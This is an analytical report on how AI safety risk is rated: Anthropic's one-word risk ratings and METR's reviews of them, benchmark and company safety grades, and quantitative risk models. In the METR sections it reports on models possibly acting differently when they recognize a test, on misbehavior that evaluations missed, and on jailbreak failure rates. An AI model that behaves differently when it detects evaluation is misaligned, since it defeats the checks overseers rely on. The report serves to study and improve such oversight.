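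A search of those conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. But finding the gap made Anthropic suspect that there are others it doesn't know about. As with misalignment, the rating rose mainly because the evidence for safety was weaker than Anthropic had thought.

### Four reviews that agree with the rating

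METR, the AI evaluation organization, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the trial run. In 2026 it published four reviews of individual risks and agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, though often for different reasons than Anthropic's.

In March, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. Its main worry was that Anthropic's tests for misalignment could miss problems, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had not caught.

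METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence against frequent or obvious failures, but weak evidence against rare ones. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, four weeks would still pass without one more than 99.9% of the time. Those weeks are better evidence about smaller warning signs, which would probably come first and more often.

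In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research. The concern is that AI could advance science and technology, including AI development itself, faster than society can cope with. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at estimating such things. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

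That mistake probably mattered less than the small sample size. Suppose a survey asks 20 people, chosen at random from a large staff, whether a model could replace a researcher, and all 20 say no. At 95% confidence, the share of the whole staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14%. With 19 noes and one blank, the limit rises only to about 15%. But the miscount still makes a summary of the survey look more unanimous than the survey was.

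METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it can do all of it. METR thought the report had not shown that the risk was "very low", and would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field.

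By October the rating for misalignment was "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with it as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Even a correct rating of "low" has little support if the method would have given the same rating when the risk was high.

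METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but it removed nothing, and METR says it changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review.

The fourth review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), returned to automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give a warning well before the danger arrives. But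 few people who saw only the word "low" would guess that the threshold might already have been crossed.

### Size, evidence and reason

A rating like "very low" merges the size of the risk, the strength of the evidence, and the reason the risk is small. Anthropic's own reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview show how much these can differ under the same two words:

| | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
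|---|---|---|
| Rating | Very low | Very low |
| Size of the risk | Not negligible | Higher than for previous models |
| Strength of the evidence | Close resemblance to an earlier model in wide use; no dangerous goals found in tests | Better tests and monitoring, but less resemblance to earlier models and known errors in training and testing |
| Main reasons the risk is small | Probably no dangerous goals; limited ability to carry out complex secret plans | Probably no dangerous goals; best-aligned model so far; release only to selected customers |

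Anthropic had improved its tests for Mythos Preview, but the jump in ability was larger than between earlier releases, so it gave less weight to its good experience with older models. It also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors were a significant danger yet, but said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

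People need the three pieces of information for different decisions. A regulator needs to know the size of the risk to decide whether to intervene now. Someone deciding whether to pay for more tests needs to know how strong the evidence is, because a risk rated small on weak evidence may turn out to be large. Anyone judging how long the rating will last needs to know the reason behind it.

Of these, the reason for the rating is the easiest to overlook. A dog may be unlikely to hurt anyone because it is gentle (alignment), on a leash (safeguards), or still a puppy (limited capabilities). All three dogs could be rated "very low" risk today, but the puppy will grow. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities. If they are right, the "low" rating could stop being accurate after the next large improvement in capabilities, even if Anthropic's training and safeguards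 stay as good as they are now.

Because Mythos Preview had a limited release, Anthropic could set aside dangers from use outside the company. A general release would remove that reason, even though the model would be the same.

### Would numbers be better?

Anthropic could replace "very low" with a figure such as 0.1%, but that might mislead people more. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the figure would depend almost entirely on judgment. Mowshowitz quotes the August report, in which Anthropic says it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for the harms from automated research. An average of its employees' guesses would look like a measurement and hide their disagreement as much as "very low" does.

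A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" would avoid some of these problems, because readers could see roughly how large the risk is and how unsure the assessor is. They could also have seen whether the rating rose in August because the whole range moved or because only its upper end did. But the assessor would still need a sentence of prose to explain the reason for the rating.

The reports contain a lot of such prose, and Anthropic deserves credit for it. It lays out its claims individually, says that no single claim about Opus 4.6 was enough to rule out dangerous goals, and lists the ways it might be wrong. It also published its model's criticism that one part of the August draft was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of the reasoning, was skeptical of the reports at first but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company didn't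 have to disclose. A scorecard with one word per risk would have left out nearly all of this and given METR much less to criticize.

Some of the prose also includes figures that are more informative than the rating. In August, for example, Anthropic tested whether its models could find the causes of difficult problems that its researchers had already solved. Its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test may be a poor guide to real research, but the figures show how far the models are from 85% and that they are getting closer. Axios quotes the company as saying that its most concrete tests no longer register improvements, which has made it less confident than in earlier reports, so these figures matter more now.

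Length alone doesn't make a claim checkable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. "Very low" is an example, because a year without a catastrophe would also fit "low" or "medium".

Outsiders also can't see all of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access to private data. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, since faster progress elsewhere is one of the dangers under discussion, but the public must still take much of the case for METR's conclusions on trust.

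## What is lost when AI safety results become one grade?

Anthropic's ratings summarize the company's judgment of its own risk. Outside organizations also rate AI models and companies. They usually choose what to test, score each item, weight the items, average the scores, and convert the average into a single grade such as "Good" or "C+".

Averaging lets strong results in one area offset weak results in another. Suppose a tester measures how often chatbots refuse harmful requests about fraud, hacking, self-harm and biological weapons. A chatbot that refuses 95% of requests in each of the first three areas but only 15% of those about biological weapons has the same average, 75%, as one that refuses 75% in every area.

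| Refusal rates (%) | Average | Worst item | Minimum of 60 per item, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 95, 95, 15 | 75 | 15 | Fails |
| 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 95, 95, 95, 70 | 88.75 | 70 | 88.75 |

Scoring each chatbot by its worst item separates the first two, but it ranks the third below the second, even though the third is much better on three items and only slightly worse on the fourth. Setting a minimum for each item and then averaging handles all three sensibly, but someone has to choose the minimum.

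### What goes into the average

The newest of these scores, from Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines five tests of chatbots. The company began with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer often depends on judgment or context. This is a reasonable place to start, but the score does not measure the omitted harms.

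A model that refused every request would score perfectly on harmful ones, so Artificial Analysis also measures how often models answer harmless requests, and gives more weight to refusing harmful ones. That weight can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a more helpful model refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a simple weighted average, the helpful model ranks first unless refusing harmful requests counts for more than about 74% of the score.

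When several tests in a grade measure the same trait, that trait can count for more than anyone intended. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) across 192 language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. If five of eight equally weighted tests in an index mainly measured refusal, refusal would make up more than 60% of the score.

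### "Very Good" compared with what?

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit with members from industry and universities. Testers send a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. The chatbot receives one of five grades based on the share of its responses that break the rules.

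Four of the grades depend on a comparison with a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that are small and fairly open, and uses the worse of their two scores. MLCommons currently offers version 1.0 of the safety test, which insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports it extended to French, and a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* show what failure rates the grades can cover:

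| Grade | Violating responses, compared with the reference | Failure rate in the draft jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (fixed limit of 0.1%) | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | 0.1–7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | 46.3–100% |

One system graded "Very Good" might fail on one prompt in 500 and another on one in 14, about 36 times as often. A system graded "Good" can fail on more than a fifth of the prompts, which few people would guess from the grade.

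A system's grade can also fall even if the system hasn't changed. The cut-offs above imply a reference score of about 15.4%, so a system that fails 10% of the time is "Good". If better small models lowered the reference to 6%, the same system would be "Fair". MLCommons wants expectations to rise in this way, but as a result, grades from different dates may not be comparable. MLCommons therefore requires anyone who quotes an overall grade to give the language, benchmark, version, system and date of retrieval, but not the failure rate.

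The draft jailbreak test covered 39 unnamed systems. Under attack, 29 dropped by one grade and six by two. A drop from Good to Fair could mean that failures rose from 23% to 24%, or from 8% to 46%. The four systems that kept their grades may also have done worse under attack, and any already rated Poor could not have dropped because Poor is the lowest grade.

The overall grade pools all 12 hazard categories. If each category has the same number of prompts, a system that fails 2% of the time in eleven categories and 60% of the time on self-harm has an overall failure rate of 6.8%, which is "Very Good" on the cut-offs above. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, so a buyer who looked at those grades would see the problem.

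### Seven reviewers and nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, governance and plans for existential safety. Seven outside experts grade the companies, though not every expert grades every domain. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

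The scale is the one American universities use, on which a B- is worth 2.7 points, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a D- 0.7 and an F nothing. The overall letters in the July 2026 results table fit a rule of always rounding down. Rounding to the nearest letter would change six of the nine:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
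| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Neither rule is wrong, but one of the institute's main findings depends on which rule it used. It reported three failing companies, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If it had rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would have failed. The institute also gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ in its text but a C in its table.

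News readers often see only the letters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher and was 0.02 points short of a C+.

Ranking companies by their domain letters can give the wrong order. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a higher one in governance, but its overall score is 0.01 lower. The institute averages the scores behind the letters, so Z.ai must have scored higher in some of the domains where the two companies got the same letter.

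The average also hides how far the reviewers disagreed. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell which. Its summary of the comments shows some disagreement about governance at the lower-ranked companies, where some reviewers found little to evaluate and others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

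However, changing the domain weights would rarely change the order of the top four companies. Judging by the letter grades, Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind at least as well as Meta. The weights matter more further down. Meta is well ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall but has a D- for current harms, where Alibaba Cloud has a C-. Based on the point values of the letters, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if current harms counted for more than about 39% of the score instead of 17%.

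Some of the evidence behind the grades is also averaged. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave its reviewers results from a Stanford benchmark, HELM AIR, on which OpenAI's model averaged 0.93 and Anthropic's 0.90. OpenAI's model was ahead in only one of the four risk categories, by 0.98 to 0.81, and it tied in one and was behind in two. Without the category where OpenAI's model was ahead, Anthropic's would have had the higher average.

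### Re-weighting twelve safety frameworks

The nonprofit SaferAI, whose survey quoted NVIDIA's formula, also scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers rated each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria in four dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them (with safeguards, for example), and governance. The four dimensions count equally. SaferAI published the score for each dimension, so anyone can try other rules. The table shows the top five companies:

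| Company | Published score | Governance 10%, other dimensions 30% each | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 31.3% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32.9% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 22.5% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22.2% | 12% |

Anthropic comes first in the published ranking because it scores 49% on governance, against 35% for OpenAI. OpenAI would lead if governance made up less than about 19% of the grade, with the other dimensions weighted equally, or if each company's grade were its lowest dimension score. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped write, falls from third to fifth when governance makes up only 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI remain the top two under all three rules, so their lead over the others is more reliable than their order.

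The one-point gap between them is also small enough to depend on a few judgment calls. In the middle of the scale, the researchers could score a criterion only 25%, 50% or 75%, and they acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one of them by 25 points would change the total by about 0.4 points, so three such changes in OpenAI's favor would erase Anthropic's lead.

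Equal totals can hide different weaknesses here too. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall, but for treating risks xAI scores only 5% and NVIDIA 14%.

The choice of criteria matters as much as the weights. SaferAI scored only the commitments in the frameworks, and gave credit for them whether or not they were well designed. Meta scores just above Google DeepMind on this measure, but well below it in the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers much more than frameworks. Both results could be right, because a company can write a detailed framework and still do less safety research than its rivals.

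### How good is the test itself?

A benchmark can mislead people even when evaluators add up its results correctly. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies 57 ways this can happen. For example, a developer may train a model on the test questions, or the questions may cover too little of what users do. The paper's rating system, BenchRisk, scores benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how well they guard against such failures in five dimensions, including correctness and longevity (whether a benchmark stays reliable over time).

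AILuminate did best of the 26 benchmarks, averaging 74, with a score of 51 on its weakest dimension. AIR-Bench, the test behind the HELM AIR results, averaged 34 and scored 4 for longevity. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), another source for the Future of Life Institute's index, combines five tests. BenchRisk covers two of them, which averaged 49 and 30 and scored 0 and 5 for longevity, respectively. A reader can't tell from a company's C+ that some of the evidence came from tests with such low scores.

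Even the best-rated benchmark has large errors. Ghosh and colleagues think the biggest source of error in AILuminate is the AI models that judge the responses, which often mark safe answers as violations. They warn that one system's range of error can span several grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also mentions "significant uncertainty", but its main results table gives each of 15 systems a single grade.

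Ghosh and colleagues argue that the effect on grades is much smaller than it seems, because the same mistakes also raise the reference score. But the higher reference score offsets only part of the error. Suppose a system truly fails 3% of the time and the reference 8%, which should earn the system "Very Good". If the judges catch every real violation but also flag 10% of the safe answers (an invented error rate), the measured rates are 12.7% and 17.2%. The system's measured rate is then 0.74 times the reference's, instead of the true 0.375 times, and it gets only "Good". Wrongly flagging safe answers moves every system's measured rate closer to the reference's, so systems safer than the reference look worse by comparison and less safe ones look better.

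BenchRisk has some of the same weaknesses as the ratings it examines. It multiplies severity by likelihood, using experts' estimates between 0 and 1, and divides severity into four ranks adapted from the US military's safety standard. When five of the researchers separately checked one benchmark for 196 possible safeguards, they all agreed on only 117. A gap of 74 to 34 probably means something, but a gap of one or two points doesn't. BenchRisk also shares authors with AILuminate. To their credit, McGregor and colleagues publish the lowest dimension score next to the average.

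### Why the makers still give one grade

Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade for nontechnical people facing a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy or release a system. Peter Mattson of MLCommons told AIwire that the aim was a grade "a nonexpert can actually understand" (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). Most buyers won't study thousands of test responses, and without a grade they might rely on the seller's advertising.

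SaferAI hopes that companies will improve if their scores are public, since a poor score can hurt a company with regulators or with people it wants to hire. Comparison also shows what is feasible, because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The Future of Life Institute wants results that both specialists and the public can use, and it keeps most of its indicators the same so that readers can follow companies over time.

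These are good reasons to publish a grade, and all three organizations also publish much of the detail behind it. The alternative is to give each result separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, lists one of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models with failure rates of 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for cheating on tasks. Weak results stay visible in such a list, but a buyer choosing between two models must decide how much each rate matters, and may know less about that than the people who wrote the tests.

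## When is a coarse rating enough, and what should go with it?

A coarse rating is enough for a decision if every finding it covers requires the same action. For example, every NVIDIA model rated MR5 goes to an independent committee, so the person who schedules the committee's reviews needs only the rating. A customer choosing between two MR5 models needs more information than the rating, because it is the same for both.

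In a simple case, the cost of the missing detail can be calculated. Suppose two kinds of AI model are equally common and both are rated "medium". One kind has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and the other has an 8% chance of the same loss, so their expected losses are 10 and 80. A safeguard that removes the risk costs 50 per model. A manager who knew these numbers would buy it only for the second kind. A manager who knew only the rating and the average expected loss of 45 would buy no safeguards, and would miss an expected saving of 30 on each model of the second kind.

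| | Cost for the 1% model | Cost for the 8% model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only (no safeguards) | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| With the numbers (safeguard for the 8% model) | 10 | 50 | 30 |

The hidden detail is worth 15 per decision, and an assessment that reveals it is worth buying if it costs less than that.

If the safeguard cost 5, the manager would buy it for both models with or without the numbers. If it cost 100, the manager would buy it for neither. The detail has no value in either case. For a price C between 10 and 80, its value is

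min(45, C) − (10 + C)/2,

which is highest, at 17.5, when the safeguard costs 45 and the decision is closest.

Range compression is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a rating does. If a safeguard costs 50, the manager should use it when the chance of a loss is above 50/1,000, or 5%. A rating that covered both 0.01% and 4% would cost this manager nothing, although one risk is 400 times the other, because neither justifies the safeguard. Grouping 4% with 6% would cost 5 per decision, because only the 6% risk justifies it.

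An AI company can apply this test to its own decisions, as OpenAI in effect did when it dropped the levels that didn't affect its actions. But a company can't apply the test for all its readers, because it doesn't know what their safeguards cost or what they stand to lose. That is a good reason to publish some detail even when the company itself needs only the rating.

### The case for a quick grid

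Matrices are easiest to defend for screening, where a team decides only which risks need a closer look. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, describes teams with too many risks to give them all the same attention. They pick out the ones that need urgent work, deal with less important ones and monitor the rest. Whether a risk is third or fourth on the urgent list is unlikely to matter, since it will get attention either way. The UK Ministry of Defence also describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which safety issues to treat first and which to set aside for now.

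When a team screens risks with a coarse rating, it is safer to keep a risk on the list if it falls near the border between two ratings. Somebody will waste an hour on a trivial risk that stays on the list and then find the mistake, but if the team drops a serious risk, nobody may look at it again.

Talbot also values the discussion that a matrix prompts, sometimes more than the rating. In an invented example, a team considers the risk that someone slips on water from a leaking pipe in the office kitchen and suffers a minor injury. The team first rates the risk "Very Low". It then checks the incident reports, finds more than seven such accidents in ten years, and realizes that an injury would lead to an internal inquiry. The rating rises only to "Low", but Talbot points out that a plumber would cost very little. The team should fix the pipe under either rating, so the exercise was useful because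 it led the team to read the incident reports.

For this to work, Talbot thinks a team must define each risk by its consequence, the asset at risk, the source of the danger and the event. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean a foreign intelligence service stealing files or an untrained employee posting the wrong document on the company website. These events have different likelihoods and need different precautions, so two people who rate the vague description may be rating different risks.

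Talbot goes too far in writing that no tool can correctly and unambiguously compare more than a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Numerical estimates put almost any pair in order, and where the data are good, the order will usually be right. Talbot's complaint in a later post that critics choose badly designed matrices to analyze is fair for some examples, but Cox's design rules show that even a careful design leaves many pairs unordered. Talbot also has an interest in the matter, having helped build a risk-assessment platform that lets users make their own matrices.

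### Do matrices improve decisions?

There is little direct evidence on whether risk matrices help people make better decisions. In 2021 Sutherland and colleagues found hardly any earlier experiments on the question. Their own studies mostly tested understanding. A matrix was not always better than a paragraph of text, though geometric axis labels made matrices easier to understand. They also asked participants whether a city should reduce the likelihood of a flood or its impact, and changing the matrix didn't affect participants' preferences. Talbot cites no comparison between organizations that use matrices and similar ones that don't.

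Ratings can improve decisions only if they depend more on the hazard than on who rates it. Ball and Watt (2013) tested this in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, using hazards from public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, which remained widely scattered even after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt concluded that matrices used in this way may be of "little or no benefit" to people trying to manage risk rationally.

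Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar ratings once they have defined the risks and scales well. Ball and Watt traced the disagreements in ratings to people's worldviews and beliefs, which suggests that definitions would solve only part of the problem. Assessors who agree on what counts as a major injury could still disagree about how much danger children should face on a climbing frame. Ball and Watt's finding may apply less to a factory, where assessors share training and accident records.

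Discussion can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. An article from INFORMS (2009), a professional society for operations research, cites a study in which talking with others kept raising people's confidence after their decisions had stopped improving. A team can guard against this by having everyone write down a rating before the discussion. If those first ratings range from 2 to 5 and the team settles on 3, it should not present the 3 as a consensus.

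Defenders also argue that a matrix is the only option when data are scarce. Wall replies that the experts who fill in the matrix would be more useful helping to build a model. In Wall's earthquake example, geologists estimate the frequency and size of earthquakes, and engineers and insurers estimate the damage at each size. A simulation then combines these estimates into a range of total costs, so each specialist answers only questions from their own field and nobody has to guess the total. This works well for earthquakes because geologists have long records of them, but there are no such records for AI risks.

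### Writing down the range

The simplest alternative to a word is the range the assessor has in mind. A manager who should buy a safeguard if the probability is above 5% can do without it if the assessor says 0.5–2%, and should buy it if the assessor says 6–15%. If the assessor says 1–10%, the manager should consider paying for better evidence. A rating of "medium" could cover all three ranges. Even a wide range is enough for the decision if all of it falls on one side of 5%.

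*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts an existing procedure for getting such ranges from experts. The experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and can then revise them. For each quantity, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The aim is to reduce overconfidence.

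Large groups can also use this method. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely each AI risk was to cause each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years. They gave estimates for two scenarios, including one in which governments and organizations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Each estimate therefore has a time period and a set of assumptions, unlike Anthropic's "very low".

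But experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, checked whether experts gave wider ranges, as one would hope, when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, averaging 0.38. This suggests that some experts' ranges are a poor guide to how wrong they might be, although the whole group could also be wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that a recent, widely reported failure can lead an expert to overestimate that kind of risk.

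### How to read a loss exceedance curve

Krisper would replace the matrix with a loss exceedance curve, which plots the probability of losing at least a given amount against that amount. The curve falls from left to right because losing at least a large amount is never more likely than losing at least a smaller one.

To draw one, an analyst estimates a range for each input, such as the number of cyberattacks a year and the cost of each. A computer then draws random values from those ranges many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and counts how often the total exceeds each amount. Here are three points on the curve for an invented company, after 10,000 simulated years:

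| Loss in a year | Simulated years with at least this loss | Chance | Highest chance the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4,000 | 40% | 50% |
| $10 million | 1,200 | 12% | 10% |
| $100 million | 300 | 3% | 1% |

The chance of a loss between $10 million and $100 million is 12% minus 3%, or 9%. The last column gives a second curve, which Krisper calls the risk appetite. This company can tolerate its small losses but not its large ones, so it should pay for backups or insurance against a disaster before it tries to prevent minor incidents.

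A color on a matrix mixes the risk estimate with someone's view of what is tolerable. Here the two are on separate lines, so managers who disagree can see whether they disagree about the danger or about how much of it to accept.

The curve also distinguishes risks with the same expected loss, such as a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 20. The first risk's curve is a flat line at 1% that extends to 1,000 deaths, and the second's is a flat line at 50% that stops at 20. The area under each line is the expected loss, 10 deaths in both cases.

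An analyst needs to know the range of each input and how the inputs vary together, and managers have to commit to the last column. Krisper makes a good logical case for the method but doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions. The graph can also be hard to read. When losses range from thousands to billions, both axes usually need logarithmic scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for ordinary scales. For most readers, a table with three or four points is probably better.

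### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, whose project SaferAI led, made one of the first attempts to calculate AI risk in this way. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each,

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 criminals each try five attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the loss rises to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5. Only one of the four increases makes any single attack more likely to succeed, and a rating of the AI model's hacking skill would not show this.

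The researchers split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving around inside it. Experts estimated the chance of each step, assuming the attacker had completed the one before. They first set a baseline for attacks with little or no AI, then asked how each factor would change if an AI model could solve progressively harder tasks from two hacking tests.

Producing these estimates took a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and then do a second round. The researchers say the process takes weeks or months. For the other scenarios, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts,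 and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected loss. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the study's second set of estimates is probably closer to the present. Those estimates are for an AI that can solve everything in both tests, and the losses are significantly higher.

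The two decreases, in top-level espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, show how a calculation can mislead. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this alone can lower an average. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the study uses a distribution whose average is

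(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

With invented low, most likely and high values of 1, 10 and 100 for the baseline, the weighted average is 23.5. If a simulated expert then answers 8, 12 and 20, the weighted average is 12.7. The most likely value has gone up, but the average has fallen by almost half because the expert left out the extreme cases.

On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies these quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the expected loss would be 97% lower. In the study, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

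Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They see more value in comparisons and in showing experts where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may not notice that one expects many small thefts and the other expects a single disaster. They will see the difference if they each fill in the four factors.

### Orders of magnitude with written reasons

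Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power have long used probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method doesn't transfer directly to AI because a neural network, unlike a power grid, can't easily be divided into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

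In their version, assessors therefore estimate probabilities in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact values. They trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work backward from potential harms to the abilities that would enable them. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate in a workbook, which combines the estimates into a report card.

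Those bands look much like the cells of a matrix with logarithmic axes. The main improvement is that assessors write down their reasons. If an assessor puts a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 because the model can't use laboratory equipment, a reader will know to question the estimate once the model can. The method has produced a usable tool, but it needs assessors with the time to examine many possible paths to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is a co-author of that paper.

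Jackson, Murray and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts and acknowledge unsolved problems. The most serious is that nobody can check these models against outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes they describe have not happened. Waiting would also teach us little. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to have a 1% or an 8% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without one, the probability that its annual risk is 8% would still be 32%.

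Most risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for such links quickly becomes difficult as inputs are added, because five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten have 45. The models also cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so many of them give a minimum estimate of the risk. A minimum can help a company compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

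Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models and checking whether they produce the same ranking. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but both show that safeguard A prevents more harm than B. That is enough for a company that has already decided to buy one of them, but a company deciding whether to buy any safeguard needs to know the size of the risk.

### When a number is worse than a color

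Numbers can also create false precision. The workshop participants worried that extra detail in a model could give a "false sense of accuracy" when the evidence is poor. Ziosi and colleagues note a similar warning in the risk management literature that scores are easy to compare and add up but can hide uncertainty.

The two AI models rated "medium" show when this matters. Suppose an evaluator reports which of them has the 8% risk but is sometimes wrong, and the manager buys the safeguard whenever the evaluator says 8%:

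| How often the evaluator is right | Average cost per decision | Saving compared with the rating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 30 | 15 |
| 80% | 37 | 8 |
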